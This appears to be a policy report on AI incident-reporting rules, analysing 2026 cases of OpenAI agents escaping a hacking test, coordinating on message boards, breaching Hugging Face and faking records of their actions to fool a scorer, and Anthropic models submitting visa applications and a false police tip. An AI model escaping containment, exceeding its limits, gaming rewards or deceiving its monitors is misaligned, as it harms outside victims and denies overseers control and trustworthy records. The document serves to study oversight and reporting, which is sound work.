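| Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | 19 in August 2025, one in May 2026 | Late September 2026 | State Department, 8 October | Anthropic and the State Department, 9 October | No AI law clearly applied |
| Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | Philadelphia police, 7 October | Anthropic and the police, 9 October | No AI law clearly applied |

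OpenAI also apologised in September because one of its agents had hacked an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. SB 53 and Article 55 direct reports to Californian and European authorities, so neither obliged OpenAI to tell the Australian government. Neither law obliges developers to tell victims either, though when OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had also got into four accounts on other companies' services during the Hugging Face breach, it said it would notify the service owners directly.

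### Two months of warnings

Less serious events occurred in OpenAI's own systems up to two months before the breach. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, starts on 8 May, when an agent in training could not finish a task without the internet and tried, but failed, to get access it was not supposed to have. Within days, agents were leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

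On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were taking a test of hacking skill. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI then found that the agents had gained administrator powers over the affected system. OpenAI took the system offline, warned the company that makes the software, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

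Hugging Face discovered the attack first, stopped it by itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had also contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found credentials that the company's agents had collected, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced because of the attack.

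OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Its staff noticed several of the events but did not recognise what they meant. Training may have made things worse, since OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

The events of May and June were precursors, much like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. Probably no rule in force made them reportable, because they had caused no serious harm. A broader rule would not necessarily have prevented the breach. If OpenAI had reported the forbidden internet access on 26 May, officials would have had 46 days to read the report, understand it and get OpenAI to act. OpenAI's own security staff had all the logs and did not manage this. Requiring a report might still have helped, because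 someone senior at the company would have had to sign it, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the importance of the agents' message board in early July.

### Why California received no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his testimony.

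Nobody was killed or injured, and the breach did not cause catastrophic harm, which rules out three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. The remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, is harder to rule out because it requires no injury.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading of the exclusion is probably too broad, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception.

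There was also evidence of deception. OpenAI had invited METR to study the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained successful faking, all on a small scale.

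But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks. It is debatable whether a scorer counts as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The agents also discussed these attempts openly in their written reasoning, which OpenAI could read. The deception would also have had to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. So Snow may well have been right, but the lack of injuries does not settle the question. He testified 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their evidence about the faked records.

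The agency later defended the result, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is generally sensible, since a state office for AI catastrophes has little use for a report about a salesperson's stolen password. But it does not fit this case very well, because the intruders were the AI company's own models, acting without instructions, and the victim was someone outside the company.

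Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes the breach would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, but nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed what OpenAI's staff missed.

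Officials used their general powers once the breach was public. California's attorney general opened an investigation and Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena. It is less clear what federal officials knew beforehand. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had informed the bureau, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

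### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger security throughout development to stop models getting around a company's internal controls.

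Reports disagree about how much OpenAI had changed its position. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI once opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates the opposition to 2024, but the bill before the governor that year was SB 1047, which Mission Local says OpenAI's leaders opposed. At the least, OpenAI had resisted SB 1047 and was now asking California to strengthen its successor, SB 53.

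OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably Anthropic's breaches of outside organisations. It would not clearly cover the German wiki, the visa applications or the false police tip, because none of these obviously put confidential information at risk. It would also miss most of the warnings of May and June, when agents were mostly getting around OpenAI's own controls. For those, the company proposed better security but did not say that anyone outside should be told. Even the first part of the request, as Engadget quotes it, is for a duty to monitor and does not mention reporting.

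### Did European law require a report?

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public on 21 July, the day after it linked its agents to the breach. If its first message to the Commission counted as a report, OpenAI was well within the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

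OpenAI may not have been required to send it. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that nobody is sure how this exception applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. The exception seems to be written for planned trials. One could argue that a test becomes a real-world test once agents attack real servers, or that the developer was still doing exempt testing because the escape was an accident.

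Küsters's analysis for the German think tank cep, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because of this exemption. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Article 55 applies once a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the main model in the breach. But the breach also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that this model was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it.

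*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, Lawfare, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement shows how both claims could be true. If OpenAI had run the same test using only the prototype, the agents might have broken into the same servers and taken the same data, yet OpenAI could have argued that the Act covered none of the models involved. Coverage would then depend on which models the company happened to include. The most capable models tend to be the newest, and these are the most likely to be unreleased.

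The breach also had to be a "serious incident". The agents took production credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code, but they injured nobody, and it is debatable whether this was serious harm to property. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the breach much better.

OpenAI may have sent its report without being legally required to. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that is unsure of its duty can therefore report to be safe. OpenAI was also about to announce the breach publicly, so it lost little by telling the Commission first.

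### Two cases that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI seems to have been less forthcoming about events it had not announced. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some of the agents also probed the site for security flaws.

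In response to this case, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said later in September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Both accounts can be true if Regnier meant the report about Hugging Face.

Euractiv focused on the case of RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

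That reading could be legally correct. Filling a wiki with notes is a nuisance, but it is hard to call it serious harm to property. Still, knowing about the wiki would have been very useful to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Agents started using it on 11 May, and on 12 May an agent inside OpenAI left the first request for help in the company's shared internal service. An official who knew about both in May could have seen that agents were finding ways to communicate in more than one place, two months before some 700 of them coordinated an attack. But it is unclear whether OpenAI knew about the wiki then, and the company could have reported it only if it did.

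The Commission could do little to enforce the rules when these incidents happened, because its powers to investigate and fine developers began only on 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. By 1 September it had used them to send formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, says that the office questioned the two companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, so a company might challenge the requests. Even so, the requests are the clearest sign that any AI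 law in force gave officials more than the companies chose to tell them.

### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic began reviewing records of its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found signs that models might have reached the internet and stopped all such tests the same day. A week later it disclosed that three models had got into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted the review. If so, one company's report led another to find its own failures within days, but that report was a public announcement, not a confidential notice to a regulator.

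Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a batch, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. That batch included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic eventually searched 481 million records.

Anthropic also changed its description of what it had found. In its September reassessment, it said it was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had gone to great lengths to upload malicious software to a public code library. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A regulator that received only a first report in July would have missed this assessment, which is a good reason for the Code of Practice to require updates.

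Anthropic found the visa applications and the police tip when it extended its search to less serious cases. In the police case, a model came across a website during a test that asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, and submitted the form. The website's spam filter caught the message before any investigator saw it. The model's instructions told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not specifically forbid submitting forms, so it is debatable whether it broke a limit. Anthropic said the model appeared to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

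Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew that anything had happened:

| | Before the developer noticed | From noticing to telling the organisation affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 8 days | 1 day |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days |
| First 19 visa applications | About 13 months | Less than two weeks |

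PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) relays the police's dates for the tip. If SB 53 had covered the tip, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline by reporting within nine days. New York's 72-hour deadline would have cut only six days from the 81. Reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they put no pressure on it to look for one.

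These events were also mild. The State Department processed none of the visa applications because all were incomplete. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes Anthropic's view that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic told the White House and every agency concerned before the administration's task force declared that such disclosure was "not optional".

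### What the outside investigators could examine

Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The investigation was voluntary on both sides, and OpenAI set its limits, allowing them to examine the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

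The agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did in July, but not say whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May or June. OpenAI's own report gives dates for the missed warnings, but no outsider has published a check of that account. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

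Three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. This was too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

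METR acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI's openness. The company invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. But a government accident investigator doesn't need an invitation and can decide for itself which weeks to examine. The AI Office's questions about security and external evaluation may cover some of what METR could not, although the public may never see the answers.

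### Silence from other developers

The incidents in the table are not a representative sample of what AI agents did in 2026, because the table includes only incidents that left traces someone outside the company noticed, or that the developer found in its own records and chose to publish. The public knows about the May and June events inside OpenAI mainly because the company investigated a much worse incident in July.

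The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to safety, as it is with English hospitals. Anthropic's total rose each time it searched more widely, although its models were behaving no worse. In July, KQED reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had not revealed similar incidents, but warned that this did not mean they had had none. Within days, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real company during a safety test.

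A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from silence is. Suppose half of all developers have had a serious control incident, and 30% of those would disclose it. The probability that a silent developer has had one is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41,

so silence lowers the estimate only from 50% to 41%. If only 10% would disclose, it falls to about 47%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

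The sample may also miss a few cases where the laws worked. Reports to California and the EU are confidential by default, so if a developer had reported an incident properly and the authorities had dealt with it quietly, the public would probably not know. California's first yearly summary should at least show whether developers have reported anything to the state.

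## Could rules written for known failures recognise a new kind?

California's incident law had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the state decided that the breach was not reportable. Legislators can write rules only for the failures they imagine. Public health officials had the same problem when SARS spread from China in early 2003. International rules then required governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of only three diseases (cholera, plague and yellow fever), so they did not cover SARS, which was new.

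The WHO's members rewrote the rules in 2005. Some diseases, now including SARS, must always be reported. For other events, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO, even if nobody knows the cause. Officials can use these rules to recognise a new disease, but the rules don't ensure that anyone reports it promptly. In December 2019, the WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the website of the city's health commission.

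### Four kinds of trigger

A law on AI incidents can define a reportable event in four ways. A harm trigger applies when an AI system has hurt people or damaged something. A behaviour trigger applies when a system does something the law describes, such as deceiving its developer. A capability trigger applies when a developer discovers that a system could do something dangerous. An open category applies to any other event that seems serious.

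Suppose a developer is testing how well an agent repairs software and has told it to work in a single folder. The agent finds a storage drive that someone left unlocked and copies 4,000 engineering documents from it because they might help with the repair. It doesn't try to hide this. A security check finds the copies two days later, and the developer deletes them. Nobody is harmed.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could evade it | The copied documents |
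|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Injuries and losses, whatever kind of failure caused them | Near misses, and harm that nobody connects to AI | Dispute the cause, or avoid finding out what happened to users | Not reportable |
| System behaviour | Listed behaviour, before it hurts anyone | Behaviour the law's authors did not describe | Set very loose limits, or monitor less | Reportable if any serious breach of limits counts, but not if the law requires deception |
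| Capability discovered | Dangerous skills, before anyone uses them | Failures that need no special skill | Test less | Not reportable |
| Open category | Potentially anything | Whatever the developer considers minor | Call the event routine | Depends on the developer's judgement |

The harm trigger can cover new kinds of failure because the law doesn't specify how the harm has to happen. If a chatbot injures someone in a way that nobody foresaw, the injury is still reportable. That may be enough in the normal-technology scenario, where failures recur and most do limited damage, but the trigger is much less useful if the first harm is a catastrophe.

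A behaviour trigger can work earlier, but only if it describes the right behaviour. California's version requires deception, so it would not cover an agent that copied the documents openly. A broader rule about breaking limits would cover that agent, but a developer could weaken the rule by setting hardly any limits. If the agent's instructions had been "use whatever you need", it would have broken no limit by using the unlocked drive.

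Capability triggers, like the one in Moran's bill, can give the most warning. But they depend on testing, so a developer that tests less has less to report, unless the law also requires the tests. They also would not cover the copied documents, because opening an unlocked drive takes no special skill. That incident is worrying because of what the agent tends to do with access it happens to find, and two systems with the same skills could differ greatly in that tendency.

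An open category can cover failures that the rule-writers didn't foresee. But the person who decides whether an event is serious usually works for the company that would have to report it.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Few researchers have checked whether triggers like these work on real cases. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to do so in April 2026. They started with 27 features that might matter when governments decide whether an incident needs an international response, and reduced them to eight criteria:

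1. **AI causation.** Did AI help to cause the event, and how sure is anyone of that?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model? Any of these is enough, even without confirmed harm.
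4. **Pattern.** Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, officials assess them together.
5. **Harm.** Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. **Spread across borders.** Does containing the event require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted event reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

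The researchers tested ten cases against these criteria in order. For each case, they asked what evidence was available at the time and where the criteria would have raised an alarm. They then changed some of the facts to see whether the answer changed. "Escalate" means governments should coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

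| Case | Result | Important factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met the test for immediate escalation |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, including minors | Escalate | Many small harms assessed together |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
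| Users of several chatbots suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Many small harms assessed together |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Model and operator unknown |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
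| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian-aligned network planted false stories for AI companies to collect as training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

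The criteria escalated five cases, raised an alert for two and discarded three. They worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. The results don't give a detection rate, because the researchers wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the outcomes. Every case was also already public, so the exercise can't show how many unknown incidents the criteria would find.

Two of the successes look doubtful. Individual Grok images and chatbot conversations were too minor to escalate, so the researchers grouped each kind together. They report that neither group reached "severe" in any category of harm by the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored one level lower in several categories, and the scale has no way to add those scores up. The decision to escalate therefore seems to rest on the researchers' judgement that the harm was obviously severe. That judgement is reasonable,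 but another assessor using the same scale could have decided differently.

The ricin case raises a different problem. The criteria start with AI's role, which nobody may know early in an investigation. The researchers want events like a weapons plot escalated immediately, but uncertainty about AI's role could prevent that.

### Why existing rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to under-detection in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and similar frameworks.

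Existing rules often require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when waiting is dangerous. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon but not what that person does next. The police might eventually see the result without knowing that AI was involved. The researchers would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the risk and its consequences.

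Rules also tend to assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and a reviewer looking at each one separately could miss the scale of the problem. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If one flaw let agents steal $30 million from each of 40 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act makes banks and other financial firms combine incidents that have the same root cause.

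Some legal thresholds are too vague to test. To report every breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, a developer would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would show up in its own data. California's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easy to apply but leave out a great deal. The financial rules fall in between, with criteria such as whether an incident affected more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasted over 24 hours, or cost more than €100,000.

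Rules also require an event with a beginning and an end, which some serious harms don't have. A better trigger would not solve this by itself. The researchers point out that triggers depend on definitions of harm, and that both depend on someone collecting the data.

### The American definition of a control incident

Two of those patterns are absent from voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The three American agencies published it on 16 October 2026. It uses the phrase "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

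The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI system takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits or oversight. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), those limits can be implicit as well as written. The agencies contrast a control incident, where the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both.

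A common definition of an AI cybersecurity incident requires that something jeopardise a system "without lawful authority". This can leave out an agent that has a valid password and permission to use a tool but uses it for something its operator never wanted. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

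NIST's earlier proposal, set out in the slides *AI Incident Management* for a workshop in May (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), separated attacks on AI from "AI-induced incidents", which it defined as cases in which AI's development, use or malfunction caused harm. The October definition does not require harm. A likely reason is that the guidance concerns training and testing, where the operator's limits are the main protection for everyone else. If an agent gets past those limits without doing damage, the protection has still failed, and the next agent might do damage.

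Copying the documents would probably count as a control incident, if 4,000 documents are "significant". The drive being unlocked wouldn't change that, because the guidance's examples include exploiting a weakness caused by human error. Other examples include moving physical machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the drive had been locked and the agent had guessed the password a few times before giving up, that could be a near miss. It is further from harm than most near misses in aviation, because the agent would still have had to get in and then do something damaging. The agencies ask developers to share both control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, after making any reports the law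 requires.

The weakest part of the definition may be the word "uninstructed". Attackers sometimes hide commands in a web page or email that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The guidance treats the resulting actions as instructed, so they are not control incidents, though many would still be cybersecurity incidents. An executive at the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this exclusion creates a blind spot. Both kinds of event look much the same to the company whose data an agent has taken.

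It may also take weeks to tell a control incident from a prompt injection. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because officials can rarely establish it when they first assess an incident, and the source of an agent's instructions can be just as unclear. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting a control incident could say that it suspected an injection and was still investigating. It would be safer to report the action first and classify the cause later.

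### Harms without a single event

Psychological harm from chatbots has no obvious starting date and may never end. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania. They also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user (roughly, to weaken their ability to think or act for themselves). That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

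An ordinary reporting trigger works badly for these figures. Companies would be reporting constantly if 500,000 people in crisis counted as an incident, but nobody would have to report the problem if they didn't. The researchers suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and report any spike, sustained rise or crossing of a fixed threshold.

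A 5% rise in the weekly count would be easy to distinguish from chance variation. Even if the count had a variance 12 times its average, as some press-based incident data did, it would typically vary by √(12 × 500,000) ≈ 2,450 people, or about 0.5%. Changes in measurement are a bigger worry. If a company updated its detection software and the new version flagged 10% more conversations, the count would rise by 50,000 with nobody worse off.

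An alarm that sounds when the number jumps 10% in a week would stay silent if the number rose 1% every week, although after a year it would be 68% higher. A fixed limit on the number itself would catch that rise. But even a good tolerance system counts some harm as normal, and if companies set their own baselines, they will decide how much.

Several systems can also cause harm together, even when each does roughly what its operator wants. A hospital's ordering agent might double its orders whenever deliveries run short, while a supplier's agent cuts deliveries to any customer whose orders suddenly jump. Together they could leave the hospital without a drug. A behaviour trigger would miss this because neither agent has broken a limit. A harm trigger might apply once patients suffered, but each company could reasonably blame the other's system. To find the cause, an investigator would need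 both sets of records and a way to match them. Sidhu and colleagues note that today's agents' memory systems may not support that kind of tracing.

More sharing between developers would not reveal every such case. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence operations in the April study. One audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the planted stories 33% of the time. Pooling all the developers' records of their own systems would not have exposed the campaign.

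Once a company publishes an open model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computers, and the company receives no logs. A capability trigger can still work before publication, when the developer can cancel the release. After that, reporting depends on other people noticing problems. Nobody had identified the model or operator behind the coding agent that targeted a maintainer, so a law that placed duties only on developers would have had nobody to apply to. The maintainer or the website where the incident happened could have reported it. A cloud company might know who rented the computers. If the operator ran the agent at home, perhaps only the victim would have any evidence.

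### Which records would reveal a new failure?

People can recognise a new kind of failure after the day it happens if someone keeps enough evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what that evidence should be and divides causes into three groups. System factors come from how a developer built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. "Cognitive errors" are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, a term the paper uses to describe behaviour without assuming that agents think like people.

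In the case of the copied documents, investigators would want to know whether the agent ever received the instruction to stay in one folder. If it did, they would ask whether it misread the instruction, or understood it and went to the drive anyway. A missing instruction is easy to fix, but an agent that understood the limit and ignored it is a more serious problem that other developers would want to hear about. A harm report would look the same in all three cases, because there was no harm.

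Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some information in every report and keeping the more sensitive material for investigators who ask.

| Records | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts, with private details removed | All inputs and outputs of each component, including the model's written reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, and any settings that aren't sensitive | Training details, a log of changes, and secure access to the same version |
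| Tools | Each tool's name and version, and what it let the agent do | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent gained access, and any errors |

A log of changes to a model can matter as much as the incident record. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. The cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. Nobody could have identified those changes from the model's responses alone.

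In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, but outsiders can't tell from the published advisories whether the assistant mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. They would need the email, the model's reasoning and the details of Microsoft's defences. The same records would show whether an agent's action was "uninstructed" under the American guidance.

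Investigators may also have to recreate the failure, which is difficult because an AI system can respond differently to the same situation. Participants in NIST's May workshop raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If a failure happens in one run out of 100, then 100 repeat runs have only about a 63% chance of reproducing it (1 − 0.99^100), and a 95% chance requires about 300 runs. A developer that replays an incident a few times and sees nothing wrong has learned very little. The developer also needs the same version of the model, which is one reason for the October guidance's request that developers preserve weights.

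A company could easily delete the evidence before anyone recognises the incident. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for detected violations. The company took 72 days to find the false police tip in its own test records. If a similar event had happened in a customer's account, the log might have been deleted by then. Longer storage would help investigators but put more private conversations at risk, so Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where agents do riskier work, such as handling money.

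The agent's own account is not fully reliable either. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and training a model not to write about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. The guidance therefore recommends logs that agents cannot alter, and checks by people and by models from a different family. It also recommends that developers keep records of actions their controls blocked, since these may be the only trace of a near miss. The Mitiga executive adds that a victim's servers keep their own logs, which an agent has less opportunity to tamper with.

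Poor records can make even a minor failure very disruptive. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that can't tell why its AI misbehaved, or how far the problem extends, may have to shut down far more than it needs to.

### Would an open category be too vague?

Critics of open categories have a strong case. A company that faces a large fine should be able to find out in advance what it has to report. If the law covers anything "serious", a cautious company might report every odd answer its chatbot gives, and officials would have to sort through all the trivial reports. Less cautious companies, the ones most in need of attention, could decide that nothing they saw was serious, so officials would get very few reports from them.

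Novelty would be a poor way to define the category. Gomez and colleagues considered and rejected it because a new event isn't necessarily important. For example, no government needs to know that a chatbot has suddenly started answering every question in rhyme, even if that behaviour is new.

A law could follow the WHO's approach and attach factual questions to the open category, such as whether a safeguard failed and whether the same failure could happen elsewhere. The copied documents would qualify on both counts, since other developers also leave drives unlocked, but the rhyming chatbot would not. A company could still give misleading answers, but an inspector with the logs could check whether a safeguard had failed much more easily than whether the company had sincerely thought the event minor.

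Reporting in stages would limit the burden, since the first notice could be a few lines long. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and the effects. The office would ask for more only if the event looked dangerous or resembled another report, and the developer would have to keep its logs in the meantime. For example, two developers might each send a short note about agents copying files from unlocked drives, and the two notes together could justify a closer look even though neither was alarming by itself.

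An open category also needs regular revision, so that common failures get their own triggers. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a classification based on the AI methods of the early 2010s would now put most incidents under "other". They also warn that constant changes make it impossible to compare years. An office could reduce that problem by keeping the original descriptions and re-sorting old reports whenever it changed the categories.

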